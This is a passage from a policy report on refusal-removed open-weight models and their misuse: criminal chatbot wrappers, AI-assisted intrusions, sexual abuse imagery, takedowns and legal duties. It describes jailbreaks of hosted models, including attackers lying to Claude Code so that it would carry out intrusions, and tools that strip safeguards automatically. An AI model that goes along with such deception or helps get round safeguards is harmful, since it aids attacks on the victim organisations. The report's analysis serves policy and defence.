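Sexual content and fiction are far more common than hacking, which appears in fewer than 4% of the models. Lin and colleagues count adult role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, alongside hacking and malicious code. That definition is too broad, because erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries. But they also found role-play involving the sexual abuse of children, which is much more serious, even in text.

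To look for criminal use more directly, the researchers searched three underground forums for the names of the models. Of the 16,106 listings they collected, 32 concerned unrestricted models. Twenty of those promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for a paid criminal chatbot. The search would have missed any seller who kept the model's name secret, so 32 is a minimum. The researchers also found unrestricted models in 52 web applications and 229 open-source projects, though most of the open-source projects seemed benign. These findings show that criminals want these models, but they include no identified victims.

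### Criminal chatbots for sale

Krebs on Security profiled the criminal chatbot WormGPT in August 2023. It closed soon afterwards, but other sellers kept using the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later services sold as WormGPT. One was xAI's hosted model Grok with a jailbreak added, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

Both were wrappers, programs that pass a customer's request to someone else's model and return the answer. A wrapper is cheap to build and easy to present as an original product. A wrapper around a jailbroken hosted model stops working when the provider fixes the jailbreak, so an open-weight model gives the seller a more reliable product.

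Both types were still on sale in 2026. The security company ThreatDown reported on a service that resold access to a hosted model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes another service, which the security company Sophos found advertised on August 24. The seller promised answers "without moral or ethical restrictions" from its own model of 120 billion weights.

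Sophos could not verify any of the seller's claims. It thought, with low confidence, that the service was built on Alibaba's Qwen. It also warned that many supposedly original criminal models are probably altered open models or ordinary models with special instructions. The advertisement listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, but the service's website listed them at about $22, $35 and $47.

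Licences for WormGPT had cost at least 500 euros, so access has apparently become much cheaper. That would make sense if sellers can download the underlying model for free. A seller can also take the money and deliver nothing, and a customer who wanted to commit a crime is unlikely to complain to the police.

In Sophos' test, researchers asked the cheapest version of the service for a simple program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and it supplied source code with an explanation in Russian. They did not run or check the code. Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?* describes the lack of restrictions as lowering the technical barrier to cybercrime. That is plausible for someone who can't set up a model alone, but a customer who can't write a simple program may also be unable to tell whether the supplied one works, or to fix it.

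### What attackers have used

The best-documented AI-assisted attacks of 2025 involved hosted models. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In November, it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had jailbroken the model by lying to it about the purpose of the work. The model sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

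OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. Most had added AI to methods they already used, and OpenAI did not think its models had given them new ways to attack.

In November 2025, Google's researchers reported that a Russian military hacking group had used malware against Ukraine that, as it ran, prompted a Qwen model to generate commands. Qwen's weights are open, so the group could have altered the model or run it privately, but the malware used the ordinary version through Hugging Face's online service.

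By late 2026, attackers were leaving more of the work to AI agents. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that Google had seen state-backed groups and criminals adopt systems of several cooperating agents. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes a campaign by a group linked to China. Investigators confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations, fewer than 5% of those targeted. They may have missed some, but the damage was clearly smaller than the number of targets suggests.

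Attackers who use AI may still rely on familiar methods. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026), written for the security group Cisco Talos, reconstructs an apparently AI-assisted operation against a Vietnamese government server. The attacker surveyed the server, attacked its login credentials and tried to exploit its web applications and mapping software. Human hackers have used these methods for years, though perhaps not as quickly or against as many targets at once.

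A model's name may not show whether an attacker ran it privately. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations. DeepSeek publishes its weights and also runs a hosted service, so an attacker who uses its models could have a private copy, an altered copy or an ordinary account.

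### Why capable attackers use hosted models

Some government hackers use an American company's model even though a private one would keep no records for anyone else to read. They may well accept some risk of discovery in return for a tool that works better. According to AISI, the best hosted models are ahead by the equivalent of four to seven months of progress in hacking. The attacker also doesn't have to run or maintain servers, and coding agents such as Claude Code come with software that lets the model run programs and recover from errors.

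The risk to an attacker may also seem small. Many steps in an attack look like ordinary system administration, so the model often has no obvious reason to refuse. A provider that notices the attack can close the account, but the attacker may already have the stolen data. A criminal who used a false name or someone else's account may lose little more than access to that account.

These reasons apply less as open models improve and providers strengthen their safeguards. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminal hacking has no single bottleneck, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. He imagines criminals managing teams of agents through each stage of an attack, and cites Anthropic's two cases as examples. Saxe generally favours open release, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger of open models. But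 he infers the threat from what GLM-5.2 could do, and the attacks he cites used a hosted model.

Criminals may also appear to prefer hosted models partly because their use of those models is easier to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what their own customers do, and they publish what they find. Nobody can monitor private copies in the same way. Suppose 1,000 criminals use AI, half with hosted models and half with private ones. If providers catch 20% of the first group and investigators identify the model in 1% of cases in the second, the public record will contain 100 hosted cases and 5 private ones. In this invented example, hosted models account for about 95% of known cases but only half of all cases.

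### Sexual images

The evidence is much better for sexual images, because the images circulate and trained analysts can examine them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, reported in October 2023 that it had found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and confirmed 2,978 as criminal under UK law.

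The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. Changes in where analysts looked might explain part of this more than 260-fold increase, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The totals are minimum counts because they include only the videos that one organisation found.

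Casper and colleagues found that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for generating child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2023 report found that offenders could download everything they needed and then produce as many images as they liked offline, with no chance of detection.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. The subjects ranged from celebrities to people with small followings on social media. Many of the models' descriptions indicated that their makers intended them for sexual images. The model and download counts don't show how many such images people made, because someone can download a model and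 never use it, use it only for harmless portraits, or produce thousands of sexual images with it.

Hosted models can cause the same harm if the provider's safeguards are poor. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and the unaltered model often did so in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature after a public outcry, but nobody could similarly restrict the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

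The marginal-risk argument is weakest for sexual images of real people because the model's output is itself harmful, whereas a user who gets weapon instructions still has to find materials, build the weapon and use it, and may fail at any stage. A small model on a home computer is good enough to make sexual images, so the gap in capability between open and hosted models offers no protection.

Existing defences are weak too. Platforms find known abuse images by comparing uploads with a list of digital fingerprints, but a newly generated image isn't on the list. Classifiers can look for new images on a platform, but not on someone's own computer. Open image models have also removed the need for skill, as Kapoor and colleagues observed, so a curious schoolchild can now make abuse images of a classmate within minutes.

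Supporters of open release can still argue that one more image model adds little to what people can do with the models already on their computers. This argument is less convincing for a model that can do something older ones couldn't, such as make realistic video.

### Terrorism and mass violence

Tech Against Terrorism tracks incidents in which attackers or plotters used AI. According to a summary by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress, the tracker lists more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI "acted as an operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and Tech Against Terrorism links them to more than 70 deaths.

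The tracker does not show that AI caused the deaths. That would require knowing what each attacker would have done without the AI, and whether its answers were better than a search engine's. An attacker who used a chatbot to choose a target might have chosen the same one from a map. More than 70 deaths in just over 30 cases averages about two per case, but a few mass killings could account for most of the total. The count will rise as people use chatbots for more of their ordinary planning, even if the chatbots make no attack more likely.

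Two attacks in early 2025 were linked to ChatGPT, an ordinary hosted model. The AI Incident Database (2026) includes an attempted stabbing at a police station in Tira, Israel, in March 2025. Prosecutors charged a teenager who had reportedly consulted ChatGPT, although a stabbing requires very little information. In January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available online, along with warnings.

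Small Wars Journal found the same tendency in a database of plots and attacks from 2025, in which the perpetrators used freely available AI products. They used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to create images of their planned attacks, and to refine their tactics through conversation. The conversations are the hardest use to dismiss, because the AI could encourage the perpetrator, which is what worries Hunter.

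These people used ordinary chatbots, so open models with their refusals removed played no part in the attacks. Better refusals on hosted chatbots might have helped in some of them. But the attackers used what they found convenient in 2025. If hosted chatbots refuse more often, or report more users to the police, some attackers will look for alternatives, such as the altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, which complied with nearly everything.

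In the pilot, testers judged the weapons information from nine of the 27 models accurate enough to act on. This is more worrying than compliance alone, though a test of written answers can't show that someone without training could follow them.

### A biology trial with a null result

The best evidence on whether AI helps untrained people do practical biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of harmless tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models, and the other relied on ordinary internet resources.

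About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. Only nine people succeeded in total, so even if AI had doubled the chance of success from 7% to 14%, a trial of this size would usually have failed to detect it.

AI may have helped a little on the individual tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 times, meaning AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is not good evidence against a moderate benefit.

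The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the best hosted models overall when it came out in June 2026. If the same lag applies to biology, which nobody has established, GLM-5.2 was about six months ahead of the models in the trial. An altered copy may therefore be more useful to a novice than anything the participants had.

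Better models might still fail to help if novices mostly struggle with manual skills, such as keeping cells free from contamination. Repeating the trial with newer models and many more people would test this. Until someone does, the main argument that unrestricted models greatly increase biological risk is an inference from the information models can provide.

### Whether anyone has attacked with GLM-5.3

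GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of what happens when a model with advanced hacking abilities becomes available to everyone. Fasano and colleagues concluded that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they added that defenders could benefit too. They based this conclusion on the model's abilities and on simulated tests, not on attacks by criminals.

Lambert pointed out in early October that there was little public evidence of harm. Blanco went further, writing that as of October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That would be true even if attackers had used the model in many serious attacks, provided that nobody had worked out which model they used. The statement also leaves out minor attacks. Z.ai had published the weights 39 days earlier, which is not long for an attacker to prepare an attack and for investigators to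 discover it, study it and publish their findings.

Many more security problems were reported in the following weeks, but it is hard to connect them with the model. The flaws disclosed in "Black October", some in widely used software such as the programming platform GitLab, were not attacks. Lambert notes that the suspected theft from Binance is a poor indicator of anything new because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of thefts.

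The AI-assisted attacks reported in October, November and December are more relevant because they had real targets. But an AI agent framework can often run on several models, so knowing which framework attackers used doesn't identify the model. The claim that nobody has publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 still appears correct as of early December 2026, but the broader claim that little has changed is much harder to defend, because attackers are now using AI agents against hundreds of organisations.

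Lambert had expected some increase in security incidents, so a bad October is compatible with his view as well as with Anthropic's.

### Why private use leaves few traces

After a break-in, investigators can usually study the victim's computers, any malware left behind and the addresses the attack came from. None of these reliably identifies an AI model. Two models can write nearly identical code, and a person can edit it before using it. If the attacker used a hosted model, the provider may have a record of the whole conversation, linked to an account and a payment. Any record of an attacker using a private copy may exist only on the attacker's own computer.

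Investigators can still sometimes identify the model an attacker used, for example if police seize the computer, or if the attacker boasts about the model or leaves a server unprotected. Google could name the model in the Russian case because the malware contacted it. But careful attackers avoid these mistakes, so the known cases will tend to involve careless ones.

Harm from private models is harder to document in some cases than in others. In terrorism cases, police often arrest the attacker and search their devices, so they are more likely to notice a private model. With sexual images, analysts can confirm the harm without knowing which model made the image. Hacking is the hardest case because the attacker may be in another country and never face arrest.

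The lack of attributed attacks is stronger evidence that none happened if investigators were likely to identify the model. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack before October 6. If such an attack had an 80% chance of being publicly attributed by then, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 17%. If the chance of attribution was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. The 10% figure seems closer to the truth for a private model and a period of less than six weeks.

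By the same calculation, the lack of public cases is not evidence of hidden attacks, since it lowered the estimate slightly even with a 10% chance of attribution. Anyone who believes that criminals are already using GLM-5.3 on a large scale also has to explain why no case has become public. With 20 separate attacks, each with a 10% chance of attribution, there would be an 88% chance of at least one public case.

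## Whether modified models can be taken out of circulation

Nobody can delete a model from a stranger's computer, but most people who have an unrestricted model got it from a public website, which can remove its copy. Whether removal helps depends on how many other copies exist, how quickly people upload replacements, and how much effort someone will make to find one.

### From altered model to application

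10a Labs searched Hugging Face for unrestricted models posted between January 2024 and early March 2026, and found a supply chain with a clear division of labour. Producers remove the refusals from a developer's open-weight model. Redistributors compress the modified model to fit on an ordinary computer, then repost it under their own accounts. Application builders write programs that use the copies.

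The search found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 copies per original. Merged models and harmful training datasets brought the total to 12,360 repositories.

At least 1,055 accounts produced original modified models, and 61% of them posted only one. Redistribution is much more concentrated. Three accounts are responsible for about 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest of the three takes requests from the public. A company that sells access to unrestricted models commissioned one from a well-known producer, and redistributors then made 73 copies of it.

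Producers posted about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool automated the removal of refusals. Over the next four and a half months they posted about 338 a month, so more than two-fifths of all the originals date from the last sixth of the period. The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. 10a Labs attributes 54% of early 2026's originals to it, which would leave roughly 155 a month from other methods, well above the earlier 89. Some of those may also have come from the tool, since many producers don't record how they altered a model.

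10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend an unrestricted model. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Security tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. The study classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

The 25% figure rests on a broad definition of malicious, which covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of guardrails. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. The study reports no harmless category, so a program that sorts documents counts as ambiguous if it runs on an unrestricted model. Lin and colleagues, who found far fewer open-source projects, judged most of them benign. Few of the applications in the larger study seem to have much of an audience. Together, the applications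 had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, or seven each on average.

### How far to trust the counts

GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidate repositories on Hugging Face and rejected about 30% of them. Nobody checked its decisions by hand or measured its error rate. The study also counts repositories, so it may count the same weights more than once, and it leaves out Chinese hosting sites, private repositories and direct downloads.

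This makes little difference to the question of takedowns. Even if one in ten of the repositories GPT-5 accepted was a mistake, more than 11,000 would remain. Lin and colleagues' total of 11,598 is similar, though it includes some ordinary models. Both surveys found that most of the repositories were compressed copies of other models.

### The takedown arithmetic

If Hugging Face decided to remove unrestricted models, it could start with the accounts that posted the most. The three largest redistributors had posted 4,205 compressed copies in total (2,905, 936 and 364). Removing all of these would leave 3,959 compressed copies, or about 1.1 for every original. The table compares this approach with two others and excludes merged models and datasets.

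| What the platform removes | Repositories removed | Originals left | Compressed copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from the three largest redistributors | 4,205 | 3,471 | 3,959 |
| Originals from the 22 most prolific producers | About 1,080 | About 2,390 | 8,164 |
| Every original | 3,471 | 0 | 8,164 |

Targeting redistributors removes far more modified models for the same effort, but the originals would remain, and anyone could compress them again. Banning the accounts would also remove ordinary models, which make up nearly all of the more than 26,000 that one of the three accounts had posted.

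The average is 1.1 copies, but people copy some models far more than others. One producer's 192 originals gave rise to about 1,800 compressed copies, more than nine each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. If a platform had a 90% chance of finding and removing each repository, independently of the others, a model with one original and two copies would have a 27% chance of surviving somewhere on the site, compared with 65% for a model with one original and nine copies. The removals would therefore mostly eliminate models that few people wanted.

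New uploads would also replace the removed models. In early 2026 people were posting between 879 and 1,077 of these models a month, enough to replace 4,205 in four to five months. It would take longer in practice, because the three banned accounts had posted many of those models and other people would have to take over their work.

10a Labs concludes that copying makes the models persist whatever happens to the originals. The number of copies makes this a reasonable inference, but the study did not track whether individual models remained available after a takedown. The account with 936 copies did disappear from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. They write that its models survive as copies elsewhere, but do not give a count or say whether the platform or the owner removed the account.

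### Where removed models go

Image models offer a better test. In May 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing models, announced that it would ban models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment processors. Users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July they had moved thousands to Hugging Face.

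The ban may still have had some effect. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 such models in public circulation, so 5,000 could be a small part of what was once available. The two counts covered different collections, and nobody knows how many models people kept at home. But a model saved on a hard drive is of little use to strangers until someone uploads it again, and the rescuers evidently had to find a new site that would allow it.

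Some people are preparing for a similar purge of language models. A December 2026 post on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI developers, describes a members-only archive that shares models by BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. Members earn extra credit for keeping a model that only one person still holds. At the end of November, 23 of the archive's 33 entries were models with their refusals removed. All the repositories they came from were still on Hugging Face.

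The archive has only thirty-three entries, compared with thousands on Hugging Face, so it matters more as evidence that the method works. Shutting down its website would remove the list, but members would still have the files. The post's author confirmed that the entries exactly matched the originals on Hugging Face.

Exact copies are also the only ones a platform can easily block, by checking uploads against a list of digital fingerprints, as platforms do for known abuse images. Changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint, and so does compressing it, which redistributors do routinely. For now, a platform could find most altered copies by reading their descriptions, because makers usually say which model they started from. 10a Labs identified the origin of the base model in all but about 6% of repositories. If the platform began deleting altered copies, makers would have a good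 reason to stop naming the original model.

### What removal can still do

Hugging Face gives its users free storage, fast downloads and search. Without these, a person who wants a modified model has to find a private archive and get into it, or download from a stranger and hope the file is what its name suggests. Many people won't bother, particularly those acting on impulse or curiosity.

If altered copies are taken down, anyone willing to make the effort can still download the developer's original model, as long as it is online, and remove the refusals again. By Vonk's figure, this costs about $1,200 even for GLM-5.3. At present one person pays that cost and everyone else downloads the result, so deleting altered copies can at most make each attacker pay it separately.

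Takedowns may work better for the largest models. A compressed model of 14 billion weights fits on a memory stick, while GLM-5.2 needs about 50 times as much space. Fewer hobbyists will store a file that large, and fewer still will share it for free. People also worry most about the largest models, though 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs survey had only 3 to 8 billion weights.

The application builders are probably the easiest to slow down, because they use whatever is convenient. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the removal of safety controls was automated, and 10a Labs links it to the growth of a registry, separate from Hugging Face, from which a program can install a model with one command. The registry was mentioned in 43% of the applications' instruction pages, and downloading directly from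 Hugging Face was mentioned in 14%. One family of unrestricted models powered 30% of the applications. If the registry dropped that family, about 500 applications would need a new model, whereas deleting 500 obscure originals might not affect any of them.

If an unrestricted model were taken down, each builder who used it might need ten minutes to replace it, provided another was available from the same place. Copies that users had already installed would keep working.

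GitHub could remove the applications themselves, but its rules allow most of them. It bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns that are causing harm, but exempts code that also had a legitimate purpose before the abuse. Most security tools and nearly all chatbots would qualify for this exemption.

### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's written rules focus more on what a model is for than on whether it refuses requests. According to the text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, the platform bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. These clauses do not mention removing a model's refusals.

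A model advertised as a ransomware writer plainly falls under them. A general chatbot that has only had its refusals removed is a harder case. It will write malicious code if asked, but so will some unaltered models, and its maker may have designed it for writing fiction.

Another clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, comes closer. It requires users to take appropriate steps, before uploading, to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals increases that risk. But ConductAtlas labels this as a duty on Australian users, so it may not bind others.

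ConductAtlas also records a clause that lets Hugging Face moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, so the platform could go further. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the core value behind the rules, especially consent to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. Consent is a good basis for banning sexual images of real people, but it gives little guidance on a chatbot that explains how to break into a server, because the person whose consent matters is a future victim nobody can identify.

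Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes steps short of deletion for a flagged model, such as making it less visible, asking its owner to make it private, or requiring people to request access. Anyone can report a repository, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that a report opens a public discussion. This lets the owner reply, but it also alerts people who want the model, who can save a copy before it is restricted or removed.

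### What it removed and what it left up

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face were tagged as unrestricted, according to Chris Stokel-Walker's article that November in Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. 10a Labs had counted nearly twice as many repositories by March, so removing models based on their tags would probably miss a great many.

Some of the models were openly advertised as weapons. The makers of an altered copy of GLM-5.3 described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said that it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types, in their tests. They could be exaggerating, like much advertising in this field, but their description makes it easy to conclude that the model breaks the platform's own rules.

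Hugging Face removed one model of this kind in early October but left similar ones up, and it has not explained why. It did not answer Transformer's questions, so it is hard to tell whether the removal reflected a new approach or was a response to a single complaint.

Enforcement had been patchy before. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, which the site's policy forbids. In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*, by the research group AI Forensics, criticised the site for hosting image-editing applications as well as model files. It also found user reviews comparing "undressing" services on quality and price, and likened the reviews to a shopping guide.

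The hosted applications are a missed opportunity, because switching off an application that runs on Hugging Face's own computers ends its use there, just as a provider can withdraw a hosted model. Most of the application's visitors would be unable to set it up elsewhere, although someone with the files could.

### Nvidia's purchase

In early September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Yildirim (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* that the site hosts 3 million models, so the repositories 10a Labs counted would be about 0.4% of them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that developers would "choose the models they want" and would not have to use Nvidia's chips.

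The purchase has had no visible effect on the rules. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the policy as of its last capture on October 21, and the text was still dated April 2025. The October removal came a month after the purchase was announced, but one deletion is far too little evidence to attribute it to the new owner.

Nvidia's record suggests it will resist broad restrictions. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Nvidia had led a coalition that July to build open-source security tools and had signed the open letter against banning open weights. Its chip business also gives it a commercial reason to resist. But removing a few hundred models advertised for crime would cost it almost no chip sales, and a company of its size has more to lose than a start-up if investigators trace a serious attack to a file on its website.

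### Whether to delist them

Hartford's argument that people may alter a model they have downloaded does not give them a claim on anybody's servers. A bookshop can decline to stock a book without disputing anyone's right to own it. Hugging Face would be making the same sort of choice. (Whether the law should force that choice on a host is a separate matter.)

Weidmann told Transformer that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine". This defence is fair for a general chatbot that someone wants for fiction or research, but weak for a model whose makers advertise it for writing ransomware, because they have said publicly what they expect people to ask.

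A ban on every altered model would also have odd results. GLM-5.2, as Z.ai released it, refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks, so a platform could delete a small chatbot whose refusals had been removed while still offering a far more capable model that had few to begin with.

Defenders also have reasons to want models that don't refuse. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a post on Hugging Face's site, advises security teams to have an open model ready before they need it. The advice is based on the July break-in at Hugging Face, when hosted models were no use for analysing the attack. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, which anyone can download from its developer, so the episode strongly supports keeping open models available but gives less support for keeping altered copies available.

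Researchers can learn what is in circulation only by testing models that other people have modified, as Sokhansanj, Lin and colleagues, and Tech Against Terrorism all did. Models that a laboratory modifies for its own experiments are not a full substitute. If the models in circulation moved to private archives, outsiders could no longer count them, and the next survey might show a decline in their number that had not occurred.

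Andy Arditi, whose 2024 work on refusal helped make automated removal possible, told Transformer, "I honestly feel a bit torn." The work helps researchers understand refusal, but it also helps hobbyists remove it.

Hugging Face could delete models advertised for attacks and require people to request access to altered versions of the most capable models, while leaving small general models unrestricted. This would meet some of the researchers' needs, since they could still get access, and the platform would have a record of who asked. The requirement would have to cover compressed copies as well as originals, because otherwise the first person given access could immediately post a compressed copy for anyone to download.

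## Who should bear legal duties

A legal duty is useful only if the party that has it can do something about the harm. A developer decides what a model learns and whether to publish it, but after publication it can't stop anyone from misusing a copy. An inference provider doesn't control how the model is trained, but it can close a customer's account in minutes. The table lists what each party can control and the main duties it had in December 2026.

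| Party | What it can control | Main legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data, testing, and whether to publish the weights | Paperwork in the EU, with risk duties for the most powerful models; safety reporting in some US states |
| Person who modifies the model | The change, how they describe it, and whether they share it | Almost none for removing refusals; a British offence, not yet in force in late August, for adapting a model to make child abuse images |
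| Hosting platform | Listings, search and downloads | Generally, to act on illegal content once it knows of it |
| Inference provider | Accounts, filters and records | Duties to stop and report illegal use in China; few specific ones elsewhere |
| User | What they ask for and what they do with the answer | Ordinary criminal law |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and first supplies it in the EU under its own name. A Chinese company that publishes weights for Europeans to download can be a provider too. Hugging Face is not the provider of a model that somebody else uploads.

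The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) measure models by training compute, the number of basic calculations used to train them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about a billion weights typically takes about that many calculations, so many models small enough to run on a laptop qualify.

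Providers must give technical documents to regulators and information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of open-source models do not have to provide the documents or the information, or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model, and must not charge for it. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, but neither has much to do with whether a model refuses requests.

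The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protection against theft is of little use once a company has released the weights publicly.

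A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this group, but it can't use the model's safeguards as an argument. The guidelines treat safeguards as a way to manage a risk that the model still poses. This rule is sensible for open weights, because someone may remove the safeguards within a week of publication.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, though models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. So far it has mostly held technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office expects these to intensify.

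### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is large enough. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

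The computation needed to remove refusals falls far below either threshold. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at $1,200. If all of that went on renting a data-centre chip at $2 an hour, it would buy 600 hours, or 2.16 million seconds. A chip that performs 10^15 calculations a second, running without pause, would perform about 2.2 × 10^21 calculations in that time.

| Original model | Threshold for the modifier | How many times the $1,200 job | Cost of reaching it |
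|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 1,500 | About $1.9 million |
| Without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 15 | About $18,500 |

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rental price or chip speed, which are round numbers. Real chips run well below full speed, so the true count is even lower. Some methods also edit the weights directly, with almost no training.

Although compute is a reasonable measure of how much a model has learned, it is a poor measure of whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only indicative. Removing the refusals from a very capable model leaves its capabilities largely unchanged but could well increase the systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that the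 modifier had become a provider despite using little compute. It seems unlikely to try, since its FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means.

The Act might not cover even a modifier who passed the threshold. It applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for them, and a hobbyist who posts an altered copy for fun may not meet that condition. Modifiers the Act does cover have to document only their own changes, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case they take on the full set of risk duties.

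Making every modifier a provider would be worse. It would impose paperwork on thousands of people who adapt models for translation or customer service, while people using throwaway accounts would ignore it. It would be better to put the duty on the original provider, and the guidelines' reasoning supports this. They make large modifiers responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such big changes will affect the risk. But removing safety controls is cheap and routine, and hobbyists do it to nearly every popular model. The original provider can easily foresee this and ought to include it in its own risk assessment.

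### The United States

No federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary review and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

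Thirty days would be enough for an assessment like CAISI's of GLM-5.2, which took about three weeks. But the order covers only hacking, and developers can decline to take part. It is also designed for releases that begin with trusted partners, which suits Anthropic better than a company that puts its weights online on the first day. The government was evidently willing to go beyond voluntary review. Ten days after the order, it used an export-control order to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which worked because Anthropic could switch the model off.

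The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. These laws apply equally to people who use altered models, but enforcement depends on investigators finding them.

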